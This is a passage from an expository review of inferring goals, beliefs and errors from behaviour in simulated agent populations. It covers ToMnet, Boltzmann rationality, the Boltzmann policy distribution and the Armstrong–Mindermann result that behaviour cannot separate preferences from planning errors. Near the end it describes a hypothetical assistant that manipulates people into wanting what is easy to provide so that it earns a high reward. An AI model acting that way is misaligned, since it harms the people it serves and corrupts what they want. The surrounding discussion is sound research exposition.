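Beliefs were the hardest thing to infer. Removing the belief part of the network changed its accuracy on destinations by less than one percentage point. This follows from the simulated population, in which at most five of 24 places are closed and an agent that avoids one usually goes to another of the same kind. A network can therefore predict destinations well with little information about beliefs.

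Edits to the network's predictions show the same imbalance. When Doering and colleagues replaced an agent's predicted preferences with those of someone interested only in another category, the probability of that category rose by 34 percentage points on average. When they changed the predicted belief about the agent's actual destination to "closed", the probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because agents in the simulator never go to a place they believe is closed. The response was probably weak because the goal head was trained on predicted beliefs, which were often wrong, and so learned to rely on them little. Doering and colleagues also made the same edits in the simulator and had the agent choose a new destination. The network's top prediction matched the agent's choice in 6% to 22% of cases.

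To test whether the low score came from the rarity of closed places, Doering and colleagues built a second population that keeps the eight sparse sets and adds four with six to eight closed places and four with 11 or 12. They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of places reported as closed that really are closed for the agent) and recall (the share of closed places that the network reports). F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.52, which the researchers take as support for the view that the low score was largely due to a lack of examples.

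The test walks changed along with the training walks, so a higher F1 may not reflect better learning. A program that calls every place closed has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of places that are closed, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). This score rises as closed places become more common, even though the program learns nothing.

| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Share of places that are closed | 13.5% | 29.8% |
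| F1 of the network | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| F1 of calling every place closed | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Precision–recall area of the network | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Precision–recall area of a random ranking | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The network's lead over this trivial program shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06. The last two rows use a measure that doesn't depend on the cutoff between "open" and "closed", and on that measure the lead over chance is about 0.16 in both populations. The rise in F1 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training on more closed places, but testing both networks on the same walks would.

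The appendix lists all eight sets for the sparse population, which allows an even simpler comparison. A program could ignore the agent's behaviour and always report as closed the nine places that are closed in two or three of the sets. For every 26 closed places, it would find 20 and raise 52 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.41, slightly better than the network's. A network that had learned only how often each place is closed would report the same nine places, because the fivefold weight gives an output of 63% for a place closed in two of the eight sets and 42% for a place closed in one.

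So much of what looks like belief attribution could be the network reproducing the designer's list of closed places, though not all of it is. Doering and colleagues also compared the network's outputs for the same agent and the same place, and on average it gave a higher probability of "closed" when the agent did believe the place was closed. Scoring the network's belief outputs on sets of closed places that were not in its training data would help to separate belief attribution from reproduction of the list.

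### Choices that are easy to overlook

Most of these decisions come up in any simulated population, and a designer can make them without noticing. The *range of goals* is the most basic. According to *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), most methods robots use to infer human goals assume a fixed list of candidates. If the true goal is not on the list, the method assigns the probability to the listed goals that best fit the behaviour, and its wrong answer may look confident. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) handles sets of goals too large to list by generating candidates from what the observer sees and weighing them with Bayes' rule. The designer then has to choose the procedure that proposes candidates instead of the list.

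Another choice is whether the agents' goals and beliefs are independent. Doering and colleagues' 2,040 training walks include 17 for each combination of agent and belief set, so a keen athlete is as likely to be wrong about the gym as someone who never exercises. A real athlete would probably have checked the opening hours, so a network trained on such a population will too often attribute an athlete's absence from the gym to a false belief. Explicit models often make the same assumption, but it is visible in their formulas. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) multiplies a prior over goals by a prior over the state of the world and a probability of the agent's first belief given that state. The goal does not appear in the belief term, but a critic could add it.

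The rule for ending episodes affects what an agent's choices reveal about its preferences. In the ToMnet's gridworlds, an episode stops as soon as the agent consumes any of the four objects, or after 31 steps. An agent walled in with an object it doesn't care about will consume it anyway, because the penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to less over a few steps than over wandering until time runs out. Rabinowitz and colleagues show a case in which the ToMnet correctly predicts that a trapped agent will take the blue object, whichever object it likes best. If consuming an object had no other effect, such as ending the episode, the same move would suggest that the agent liked blue.

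The way a simulated task ends can also reveal the agent's reward or goal. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, warns that hand-designed stopping rules are a significant source of information about the reward. In two popular test tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, a program can solve the reward-learning problem by learning only whether the reward for each step is positive or negative. By default, several of the library's algorithms cannot be trained on tasks whose length varies. In the campus simulator, every walk ends at its goal, so the last point always identifies the goal. Real pedestrians may stop before they reach their goal, for example to answer the phone.

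Designers also choose which worlds the agents act in, and in some worlds agents with different goals behave the same way. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a maze with three goal squares, where the agent avoids squares of lava and goes to the nearest goal. An observer learns nothing about the other two goals, however often the agent runs through the same maze. When the researchers' program chose a new maze after each run, three mazes were enough to locate all the goals and most of the lava.

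Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour. In a single fixed environment, the true reward function can't be identified. But *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if the observer can choose how actions lead from one state to another, a small number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, for agents whose choices include a certain kind of randomness, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting the future, determines the reward up to a constant.

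These results assume a known kind of planner, and changing the planner changes which worlds are informative. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, use worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before its path reveals its goal. They compute it for an environment together with a model of how the agent behaves, such as an optimal planner or one that overvalues immediate reward. A maze designed to reveal the goals of optimal agents at the first step may not do so for biased ones. If the worlds used to train a goal-inference network are poorly chosen, many training walks fit several goals equally well. The best possible output for those walks is then close to the designer's prior over goals, however long the network is trained.

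Finally, researchers choose which variables to label. The HiVAE network has three layers named after beliefs, desires and intentions, but its training used labels only for destinations. The three-layer version predicted destinations better than versions with one or two layers, though Doering and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ties the layers to actual mental states. Their later network was trained on labels that define "belief" as the simulator's list of closed places and "desire" as its table of frequencies. The planner has no label, so if a real walker always turned left at the fountain for no reason, this habit could affect only the network's estimates of where the person was going, what they liked or what they believed to be closed.

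## Random slips and consistent habits as models of error

Two agents can waste the same number of steps by making different kinds of error. Errors are *independent* when an agent draws each one afresh, so a wrong turn today doesn't make one tomorrow more likely. They are *consistent* when an agent repeats its own mistakes, such as always taking the same wrong turn at a fountain, although other agents may make different ones. They are *systematic* when a whole population errs in the same direction, for example by overvaluing immediate reward. The designer of a simulated population chooses among these kinds of error, and the choice affects how a network interprets repeated behaviour.

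### What a repeated detour suggests

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. An observer who knows that the commuter only wants to get to work has to predict which route the commuter will take on the fifth day.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known reward and a known β,

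P(a_t | s_1, a_1, …, s_t) = π(a_t | s_t)

The history appears on the left side of the equation but not on the right, so past actions don't help predict future ones once the present situation is known. If the model gives route A a probability of 12% on the first day, it gives the same 12% on the fifth, even after the agent has taken route A four days in a row. It treats those four choices as random slips, although the chance of such a run is about 1 in 5,000.

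Lowering β makes route A more likely, but route B remains the most likely choice for any positive β. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the situation, which can represent someone who is careful at one junction and careless at another. This changes how often errors occur in each place, but wherever β is positive, the model still gives the best action a higher probability than any particular mistake.

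But the observer may not know what the commuter wants. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the commuter prefers route A, perhaps for the view, in which case they would take it on 88% of days. Each day on route A multiplies the odds of this preference by 7.4, so after four such days its probability is 97%. Under this model, an observer who knows the reward ignores the repetition and one who doesn't infers a preference for route A, but neither can conclude that the commuter has a habit.

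Assuming the wrong amount of randomness is often a milder mistake than treating a habit as a series of independent slips, because a change in the reward's scale can compensate for the first but not the second. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the behaviour of agents that slip at random depends only on the product of β and the reward. An agent with twice the β that the observer assumes therefore behaves exactly like one with the assumed β and rewards twice as large. If the observer can choose the scale of the reward, the inferred rewards are too large but still rank the routes correctly.

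### A prior over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to assume that a person chooses a policy once and then keeps to it, instead of choosing afresh each time. The *Boltzmann policy distribution* gives each policy π the probability

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected return, meaning the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. To forecast the next action, the observer updates this distribution with Bayes' rule and averages over the policies:

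P(a_t | history) = ∫ π(a_t | s_t) p(π | history) dπ

The history now matters because it is evidence about which policy the person has.

The formula also needs a base measure, which is the weight each policy has before its reward is considered. Laidlaw and Dragan define it by drawing the action probabilities for each situation independently from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration α. The action probabilities of the ToMnet's random agents also came from a Dirichlet distribution, but each agent used one set of probabilities for the whole maze.

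The commuter example can be calculated exactly if there are only two routes. Let α be 0.2, the value in most of Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments, and suppose that always taking route A instead of route B lowers βJ by 3. These illustrative numbers give both models nearly the same initial forecast.

| Days on route A so far | Chance of route A tomorrow, Boltzmann rationality | Chance of route A tomorrow, policy distribution |
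|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 12% | 59% |
| 2 | 12% | 79% |
| 4 | 12% | 92% |

The policy distribution also leads to a different conclusion about an unknown goal. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance that the commuter prefers route A, and that someone with this preference would lose as much by always taking route B as someone who prefers route B would lose by always taking route A. After four days on route A, the probability that the commuter prefers it is 13%, compared with 97% under Boltzmann rationality, which treats every day as new evidence. Under the policy distribution, someone who prefers route A is about 20 times as likely to settle on it as someone who prefers route B, but once the commuter has settled, the observer learns nothing more from further days. The probability therefore never exceeds 17%, even if the commuter takes route A for years.

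The constant α sets how consistent agents' habits are. At 0.2, most agents nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. At 1, all mixtures of actions are equally likely before accounting for reward, and the forecast for route A in the example rises only from 28% to 76% over the four days.

The constant β limits how much return a habit can lose before it becomes rare, because a policy's weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each 1/β of expected return it gives up. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10, so a policy that earns 0.1 less than the best one has 37% of the best one's weight, and a policy that earns 1 less has under 0.01%. They chose this value because a lower β produced agents that earned almost no reward. Since J counts the return lost each time a habit recurs, most habits in this population reduce the total return only slightly.

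### Drawing agents from the distribution

Nobody can list all the policies for a problem much larger than the commuter's choice. Laidlaw and Dragan instead train a network that takes in the situation and a latent vector z, and outputs a probability for each action. Each z gives one policy. In their main experiments, z consists of 1,000 random numbers drawn from a bell curve and stays the same throughout an episode, so the agent's quirks persist.

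Training this network maximises

E[β J(π)] + H(q)

where q is the distribution of policies it produces and H is the entropy of q. The first term favours policies that earn a high reward, and the second keeps the policies varied. The entropy is too hard to calculate directly, so they train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the sampled policies from policies drawn from the base measure. Its scores provide an estimate of how far apart the two distributions are, which is all the entropy term requires.

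Laidlaw and Dragan then draw 50,000 policies, record one trajectory from each and train a transformer to predict each action from the trajectory so far. This is amortized inference on a simulated population, with meta-training like the ToMnet's. Unlike the ToMnet's training population, theirs comes from an explicitly written prior, made up of a formula, a reward function and the two constants. Anyone who thinks people are less consistent in their habits can raise α and draw new agents.

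The written prior still doesn't fully determine the transformer's implicit prior. When Laidlaw and Dragan cut z from 1,000 numbers to 100, the transformer predicted people as well as before. Yet when they searched for the values of z that best fitted the human data, the resulting policies predicted those data less well than the transformer did. They suggest that the transformer may be good at generalising beyond the agents it was trained on.

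### Predicting people in Overcooked

The first test used simulated people who walked around an obstacle to fetch apples. Each had a usual direction and took it between 50% and 100% of the time. The policy distribution predicted all of them better than Boltzmann rationality did, even those who chose a direction at random and so had no preferred side. It predicted this last group better because it learned that they always went straight to the tree and back, whereas Boltzmann rationality still assigned some probability to their turning round on the way.

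The main test used recordings of people playing Overcooked in pairs, in three kitchen layouts, for about three minutes at a time. The models had to predict each player's next action. Neither an optimal policy trained by playing with itself nor Boltzmann rationality did better than chance in any layout. The policy distribution, with the transformer, did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens. It needed no such recordings and adapted to each player during the game.

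Sometimes a player reached the same situation several times and made the same poor move each time. The policy distribution learned to predict that move, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a different one. The transformer also predicted people better with α at 0.2 than at 1 in all three layouts, which suggests that these players were quite consistent.

However, the overall scores exaggerate the importance of habits like the commuter's. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. Laidlaw and Dragan also trained a transformer on policies drawn from the base measure alone, with no regard to reward. Its overall score rivalled that of the policy distribution because it had learned to predict "stay", but it predicted actual moves poorly. When they left out the "stay" actions, Boltzmann rationality improved but remained behind the policy distribution.

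Laidlaw and Dragan also trained programs to cooperate with each kind of simulated person, and tested the programs with a partner that imitated human play. The programs trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those trained with Boltzmann rationality in all three kitchens. Giving them a memory of the partner's earlier actions made little difference, even though a program needs one to adapt to a partner's habits. They think this may be because such programs are hard to train.

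Laidlaw and Dragan gave both the policy distribution and Boltzmann rationality the true reward function, so their study did not test goal inference. They argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known has no chance of inferring the right reward. They expect the policy distribution to be better at inferring rewards, but leave testing this to future work. It could also be worse, because if the commuter in the example really does like the view, the observer who allows for habits is the one who gets the goal wrong.

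The policy distribution also assumes that people are close to optimal. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that, like Boltzmann rationality, it may fail for someone who is very far from optimal.

### Later populations of imperfect agents

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, compared kinds of error when the goal is unknown. They trained networks on movements of a simulated robot arm, with the true rewards as labels. In one population, the arm reached for the goal but at each moment had a fixed chance of heading for a random place instead. In another it made no random movements and reached for the wrong place:

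target = o + m (g − o)

Here g is the goal, o is a fixed point on the table and m is a constant. At m = −1, the arm reaches for the mirror image of the goal.

The network performed well even with very frequent random errors, but did substantially better with wrong targets from which it could infer the goal. In a harder version, the arm drew circles around the mirrored goal. Robots trained on the inferred rewards in this version averaged 0.93, compared with 0.96 for robots trained on the true rewards. On this scale, 0 is the starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal itself.

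These errors are systematic because every arm in a population uses the same m. The network learns the error once during training and can then undo it for any new arm. Habits that differ from agent to agent are harder to correct. If half of the arms reached for the goal and half for its mirror image, a single movement would fit two goals, and seeing it repeated would not show which goal the arm had. Schwarzer and colleagues also require the observed agents to come from the same distribution as the training agents.

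A lasting limitation can produce consistent errors too. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulate agents that look at an object in one room, walk down a corridor and then have to choose the exit with the matching object. At each step, an agent has a fixed probability of forgetting each sighting, but it acts almost optimally given what it remembers. Agents with a 40% chance of forgetting take extra looks before they leave, and those with a 70% chance turn back to check. Agents that forget everything immediately don't look at all.

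An observer who assumed perfect memory would think the trip back was a mistake. Zhu and colleagues' program instead infers how forgetful the agent is, with an average error below 0.01 after 100 steps. The program uses explicit inverse planning and is given the task and the way memory fails. The agents are all simulated, but a single number for forgetfulness accounts for behaviour in several situations, and an assistant can use it to choose how to help. In their simulations, the assistant learned to remind moderately forgetful users what they had seen and to tell very forgetful ones where to go.

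Most populations for training cooperative programs get their imperfect members from unfinished training. For instance, the 16 partners in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) include agents saved partway through learning. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) bases its agents' limits on research into human reaction times and perception. Its 45 simulated partners react late when landing a spacecraft and cannot detect small changes in speed or tilt. Each partner keeps its own average delays and sensitivity throughout.

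In a pilot with 20 people, these partners, which have slow reactions and coarse perception, played more like humans than agents without those limits did. On a measure of the difference between two groups' playing styles, the limited agents differed from the people by 4.12 and the unlimited agents by 7.41, while two random halves of the human group typically differed by 1.19. But the limits did not reproduce people's tendency to favour one side when steering. People had a bias of 0.34, compared with 0.17 for the unlimited agents and 0.10 for the limited ones. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study of how well programs trained with these partners work with people.

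*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared eight simulated humans for training an assistant that helps someone build a house in Minecraft without being told what it should look like. The assistant's network has a goal head and a head that predicts the person's next action. The two simulated humans that simply maximised reward, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational, predicted real people worst and produced the worst assistants.

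The other six learned from recordings of people, and the policy distribution was not among the eight. Adding memory to a model trained on these recordings lowered its prediction loss on people building alone from 2.13 to 1.89. The model already had information about which house the person was building, so past actions must have provided something else, such as the person's habits or what they were in the middle of doing.

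Simulated partners can also behave consistently without having any habits. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, describe an Overcooked kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish but a player who dislikes onions keeps cooking tomato soup. They give each simulated partner a hidden reward for events such as picking up a tomato, and train it to maximise that reward. They prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes that policy a best response to the other player. A player who reaches for tomatoes out of habit therefore behaves the same as a simulated partner who wants tomatoes. A program that only has to cook alongside the player doesn't need to tell the two apart, and theirs scored higher with real people than earlier methods did. But a goal head trained on the same partners would learn to report every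 habit as a goal, because all the simulator's labels are goals.

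## How the population divides behaviour into goals and errors

In Yu and colleagues' proof, the simulated partners always maximise their rewards, and for any policy there is then a reward that explains it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, fix the reward and show that for any policy there is a planner that would produce it from that reward. A player who keeps reaching for tomatoes may want tomato soup, or may want onion soup but plan badly.

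A *planner-reward split* divides behaviour into what an agent wants and how it pursues that. The reward function R represents what the agent wants, and the planner f maps R to the observed policy π, so f(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more data wouldn't help the observer work out which split is correct.

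### Any reward fits any policy

Their basic result is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner f with f(R) = π. To prove this, let f be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

In the two-café example, a walker has two possible preferences and two possible destinations, which allows only four planners:

| Planner | Destination if the walker prefers the near café | Destination if the walker prefers the far café |
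|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Near | Far |
| Contrary | Far | Near |
| Always near | Near | Near |
| Always far | Far | Far |

Of the eight combinations of planner and preference, four lead to the far café, and in two of those four the walker prefers it. An observer who considers all eight equally likely is therefore 50% sure that the walker prefers the far café, both before and after seeing the walk. For any finite number of reward functions and policies, an observer who considers all planners equally likely learns nothing about goals from behaviour, because each reward function leads to a given policy under the same number of planners.

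Armstrong and Mindermann also describe the problem as a missing term. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ_f P(π | R, f) P(f)

They write that this likelihood is "undefined without P(p)", where p is their letter for the planner. But a simulator can't draw an agent without a probability for each planner, so anyone who builds a simulated population supplies P(p), even if unintentionally. In the formula for the ideal goal head, this probability is part of p(R, f), which equals P(R) P(f) if the simulator draws goals and planners independently. Goal heads can therefore give definite answers to a question that behaviour alone doesn't settle.

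The ambiguity is much smaller when the planner is known. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the behaviour of an agent with a standard form of Boltzmann rationality determines its reward up to a "state-dependent potential". Such a potential works like a bonus that the agent gets on reaching a state and loses on leaving it, so it doesn't affect behaviour. Observing the agent in other environments can reduce the ambiguity further, as in the results of Amin and Singh and of Cao and colleagues. If the planner is unknown, even observations in every environment leave all reward functions possible.

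### Why simplicity does not settle the split

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. A contrary walker seems more complicated than a sensible one, so a preference for simple explanations might rule out the odd splits. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They construct three degenerate splits, all of which reproduce π exactly:

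- The *indifferent planner* returns π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. This person wants nothing and acts anyway.
- The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever action π takes in each situation and 0 for all others. This person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.
- The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, which is −1 for the action π takes and 0 for the others. This person hates everything they do and always chooses it.

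To see that these splits are simple, start with the shortest program for any split (f, R) that produces π. A short extra instruction applies f to R and gives π, and another turns π into one of the degenerate splits. For the indifferent planner f_π, this means that

K(f_π, 0) ≤ K(f, R) + c

where K is the complexity and c is the length of the extra instructions. No split that fits the behaviour can be simpler than the degenerate ones by more than c bits.

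Simplicity doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite either. If −f is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then (−f)(−R) = f(R) = π. The two minus signs add only a few bits to the program. The explanation that a person wants to be healthy but sometimes gives in to temptation is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the person wants to be ill but usually fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the split most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. The greedy planner makes no errors, whereas a reasonable split has to include the size of every bias. In anchoring experiments, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the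 same behaviour differently, and that people change their minds about what is rational. A reasonable split therefore seems to contain information that the behaviour does not.

This part of the argument is a conjecture. A person's policy is very complex, and the shortest program for it might first work out what the person wants and then plan with all the person's biases. The degenerate splits would then be longer than the reasonable one, by at most c bits. That difference could still matter a great deal, because if each extra bit halves a split's prior probability, a split that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely.

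However, which split gets this advantage depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for maximising rewards favours one split, and a language with a command for minimising them may favour its negation. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could even design a language in which the reasonable split is the single character "0". They restrict their results to "reasonable" languages and note that the term has no settled definition.

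The same issue arises in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the existing literature describes the method as highly dependent on the choice of machine, which plays the role of the language here. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) is more relaxed, and holds that the specific choice matters little once everyone agrees on a suitable reference machine. For prediction this is reasonable, because enough data will outweigh any constant. But two splits that produce the same policy assign the same probability to everything the person does, so

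P(f, R | data) / P(f′, R′ | data) = P(f, R) / P(f′, R′)

The odds between different ways of splitting behaviour into goals and errors never change. If everyone agreed on a language, they would also agree on a split, but they would have no more evidence for it.

Other measures of simplicity don't help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent planner remains among the simplest when running time counts as well as length, since it takes no longer to run than π itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't exclude all three degenerate splits, because each has one trivial part. They also consider requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three splits but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

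### Three designers with identical walks

A goal-inference network learns how to divide behaviour into goals and errors from the labels in its simulated training data. Suppose three designers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each simulate a population in which every walker goes either to the near café every day or to the far café every day. Ana uses the population from the derivation of the implicit prior: half the walkers prefer the near café, half prefer the far one, and a fifth of each group goes to the far one out of habit. Ben's walkers have no habits and go to the café they prefer, which is the far one for 60% of them. Cleo's walkers are contrary and go to the café they like less, and 60% of them prefer the near one.

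| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers who go to the far café | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Forecast after a walk there: far café again tomorrow | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reported probability that the walker prefers the far café | 83% | 100% | 0% |
| Average loss of the goal head on these walks, in bits | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

The loss for a behaviour head depends only on the walks, so the ideal behaviour head is the same for all three designers. The ideal goal heads differ, although they receive identical inputs. Ben's and Cleo's would each get a perfect score on new walkers from their own simulator while giving opposite outputs. Ana's would have the highest loss, even if real people do have habits. Accurately predicting real people's behaviour wouldn't show which designer is right, because all three networks would make the same predictions.

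Watching walkers in new situations does not by itself settle which behaviour reflects goals and which reflects errors. If the far café moves to another street, Ana's habitual walkers keep going to the old address, while Ben's follow the café, so observations of real people could count against Ben. But Ben can revise his simulator so that some walkers like the old street, and his walks match Ana's again. He can always do this, because a reward of 1 for whatever action a walker takes, as in the greedy split, makes any behaviour optimal. Many people would find such a preference implausible, but that is a judgement about what people are likely to want.

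Reading an agent's program doesn't settle which of its behaviours are goals and which are errors. *Humans have no values* describes an agent that presses button B(0) until an outsider presses button X. It then presses B(1) until the next press of X, when it switches back. One designer could record that the agent wants to press B(0) and that X makes it malfunction, while another could record that the same program wants to press B(1) and that X repairs it.

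*Learning human preferences* calls knowledge of an agent's algorithm "white-box" knowledge. "Structured white-box" knowledge also includes tags that identify parts of the algorithm as beliefs or preferences. Observation can reveal at most the algorithm, so someone has to provide the tags. This is so easy in a simulator that the designer may not notice doing it when they create a variable called "reward", use it to generate behaviour and train the goal head to report it.

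Such labels can be only loosely tied to behaviour, as the ToMnet's belief head shows. Its labels came from an extra output of the simulated agents, which Rabinowitz and colleagues trained to report where the agent thought each object was. They point out that these reports do not cause the agent's actions. Someone could retrain this output to report something else, with the rest of the agent frozen, and the labels would change while the agent's moves stayed the same. Rabinowitz and colleagues also acknowledge that their method depends on access to other agents' hidden beliefs, which is not available in the real world.

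Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for premises about goals and rationality that observation can't provide, and that can distinguish between splits of behaviour into goals and errors that generate the same policy. One example is the assumption that people are telling the truth when they say they regret something. What people say is also behaviour, and people sometimes lie, so without this assumption even a statement such as "I wish I'd gone to the other café" doesn't show which split is correct.

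People make assumptions all the time about which behaviour reflects goals and which reflects errors, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must have "shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations". A designer who labels a habit as an error may well be using one of these priors. The network then learns it from thousands of examples in which it is not marked as an assumption.

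### The ToMnet's goal-seeking agents

In the ToMnet's goal experiments, each agent's rewards for the four objects are positive and add up to 1. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew them from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration 0.01, so one object is usually worth nearly 1 and the others almost nothing. The agents plan optimally, so none of them ignores its rewards or acts against them.

At the usual penalty of 0.01 per move, a favourite object worth 1 justifies a detour of almost 100 steps, far longer than any episode. Most agents therefore go to their favourite whenever they can reach it. In the last of these experiments, one fifth of the agents had a penalty of 0.5 per move, so a detour of more than one step was not worthwhile for them. These agents also had favourites, but their behaviour rarely showed which objects they were.

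The effect of such agents on the inferred goal is easy to calculate in an idealised version. Suppose that every agent has one favourite, which is equally likely to be any of the four objects. A share g of the population always takes the nearest object, whatever it prefers, and the rest always take their favourite. The network then observes an agent that takes the blue object, which is the nearest. All agents that prefer blue would do this, and they make up a quarter of the population. So would the nearest-takers that prefer something else, who make up 3g/4. The probability that the agent prefers blue is therefore

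(1/4) / (1/4 + 3g/4) = 1 / (1 + 3g)

A second designer could generate the same behaviour with agents that have no favourite and take whatever is nearest to avoid a longer walk. The table compares the ideal outputs after this one observation.

| Share g of nearest-takers | Forecast: takes blue when another object is nearest | Prefers blue, if nearest-takers have favourites | Prefers blue, if nearest-takers have none |
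|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The observed agent does the same thing in every row. If nearest-takers have favourites, the probability that the observed agent prefers blue falls from 1.00 to 0.40 only because the designer changed how many of the other agents take the nearest object. The forecast also changes across rows, but it is the same under both sets of labels.

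Seeing the agent take blue in more mazes where blue is nearest wouldn't change these numbers, because both kinds of agent would do that. If it then takes a pink object that is nearest, it must be a nearest-taker. The probability that it prefers blue then drops to 0.25 if nearest-takers have favourites, and to zero if they don't.

The real ToMnet, trained with g at about 0.2, made similarly cautious forecasts after an agent had taken the nearest object. Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced the high movement cost to make the agents more diverse, and did not base the 20% figure on data about people.

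The designers also treated the high cost of walking as part of what these agents want, so an agent that passes up its favourite is making the best choice for itself. A designer who considered the same agents short-sighted would call this choice an error. The probability that the agent prefers blue would still be 0.63, but the advice to an assistant would change. An agent that hates walking would like someone to fetch its favourite, while a short-sighted one may only need to be told where it is.

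### Predicting behaviour without reporting goals

The ToMnet can predict behaviour without choosing between these descriptions because, as Rabinowitz and colleagues point out, it is "not constrained to explicitly infer the agents' reward functions". A ToMnet trained on Ana's walkers would learn to make the same predictions as one trained on Ben's or Cleo's. Predictions are enough for a robot that only has to keep out of people's way, so it need not infer what people want.

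The ToMnet's character embedding separated agents with different favourite objects even when the network had learned only to predict the next move. But in that population an agent's favourite is simply the object it goes to, and Rabinowitz and colleagues used the simulator's records to colour the plot of the embedding. The separation therefore does not show that the network can recover goals without labels.

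Two later results show more clearly that such an embedding records differences in behaviour. Some of the agents trained by reinforcement learning were blind, so their behaviour revealed nothing about their favourites, and the ToMnet's embedding of their preferences stayed at its prior. Among agents that could see but had no memory, the embedding separated two groups that Rabinowitz and colleagues had not known about, one that explored the maze clockwise and one that explored it anticlockwise. Nothing in the embedding itself identifies an agent's favourite as a goal and its direction of exploration as a quirk.

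An assistant usually needs to distinguish goals from errors. If it only predicts that someone will walk to the far café tomorrow, it can't know whether to book a table there or mention that the near one is open. Armstrong and Mindermann list three situations in which a reward function is more useful than a copy of a person's policy: when the machine has to outperform the person, when it has to act in new environments and when people need to understand it. An assistant that carries out whatever action it predicts will repeat the person's mistakes, and one that treats every predicted action as a wish is using Ben's labels.

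An assistant that makes no assumptions about goals can also do a great deal of harm. Suppose that under some reward function, the best possible policy earns b, the worst earns w and the assistant's policy earns v. The assistant's *regret*, or shortfall from the best policy, is b − v. If the person wants the exact opposite, the signs flip and the regret is v − w. The two regrets add up to b − w, the largest regret possible under either reward function, so whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the maximum under one of them. A preference for simplicity doesn't remove this risk, because a reward function and its opposite are about equally simple.

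To handle this ambiguity, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose maximising performance under the least favourable reward function that fits the evidence. This can work well when only a few reward functions fit. When the planner is unknown, they all fit, and the bound of half the worst possible regret applies to this method too. The method therefore needs assumptions about the planner before it can help.

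The split also affects whether an assistant should count manipulation as harm. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can override a person's behaviour, as a very effective advertisement might, so that the person then acts as if they wanted whatever the machine chose. Under one split, the person is still rational and has always wanted this in such circumstances. Under another, their wishes are unchanged and the machine has overridden their planner. Both splits fit everything the person does, but only the second gives the machine a reason not to interfere. An assistant that accepts the first can earn a high reward by making people want things that are easy to provide.

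### Training on all computable programs

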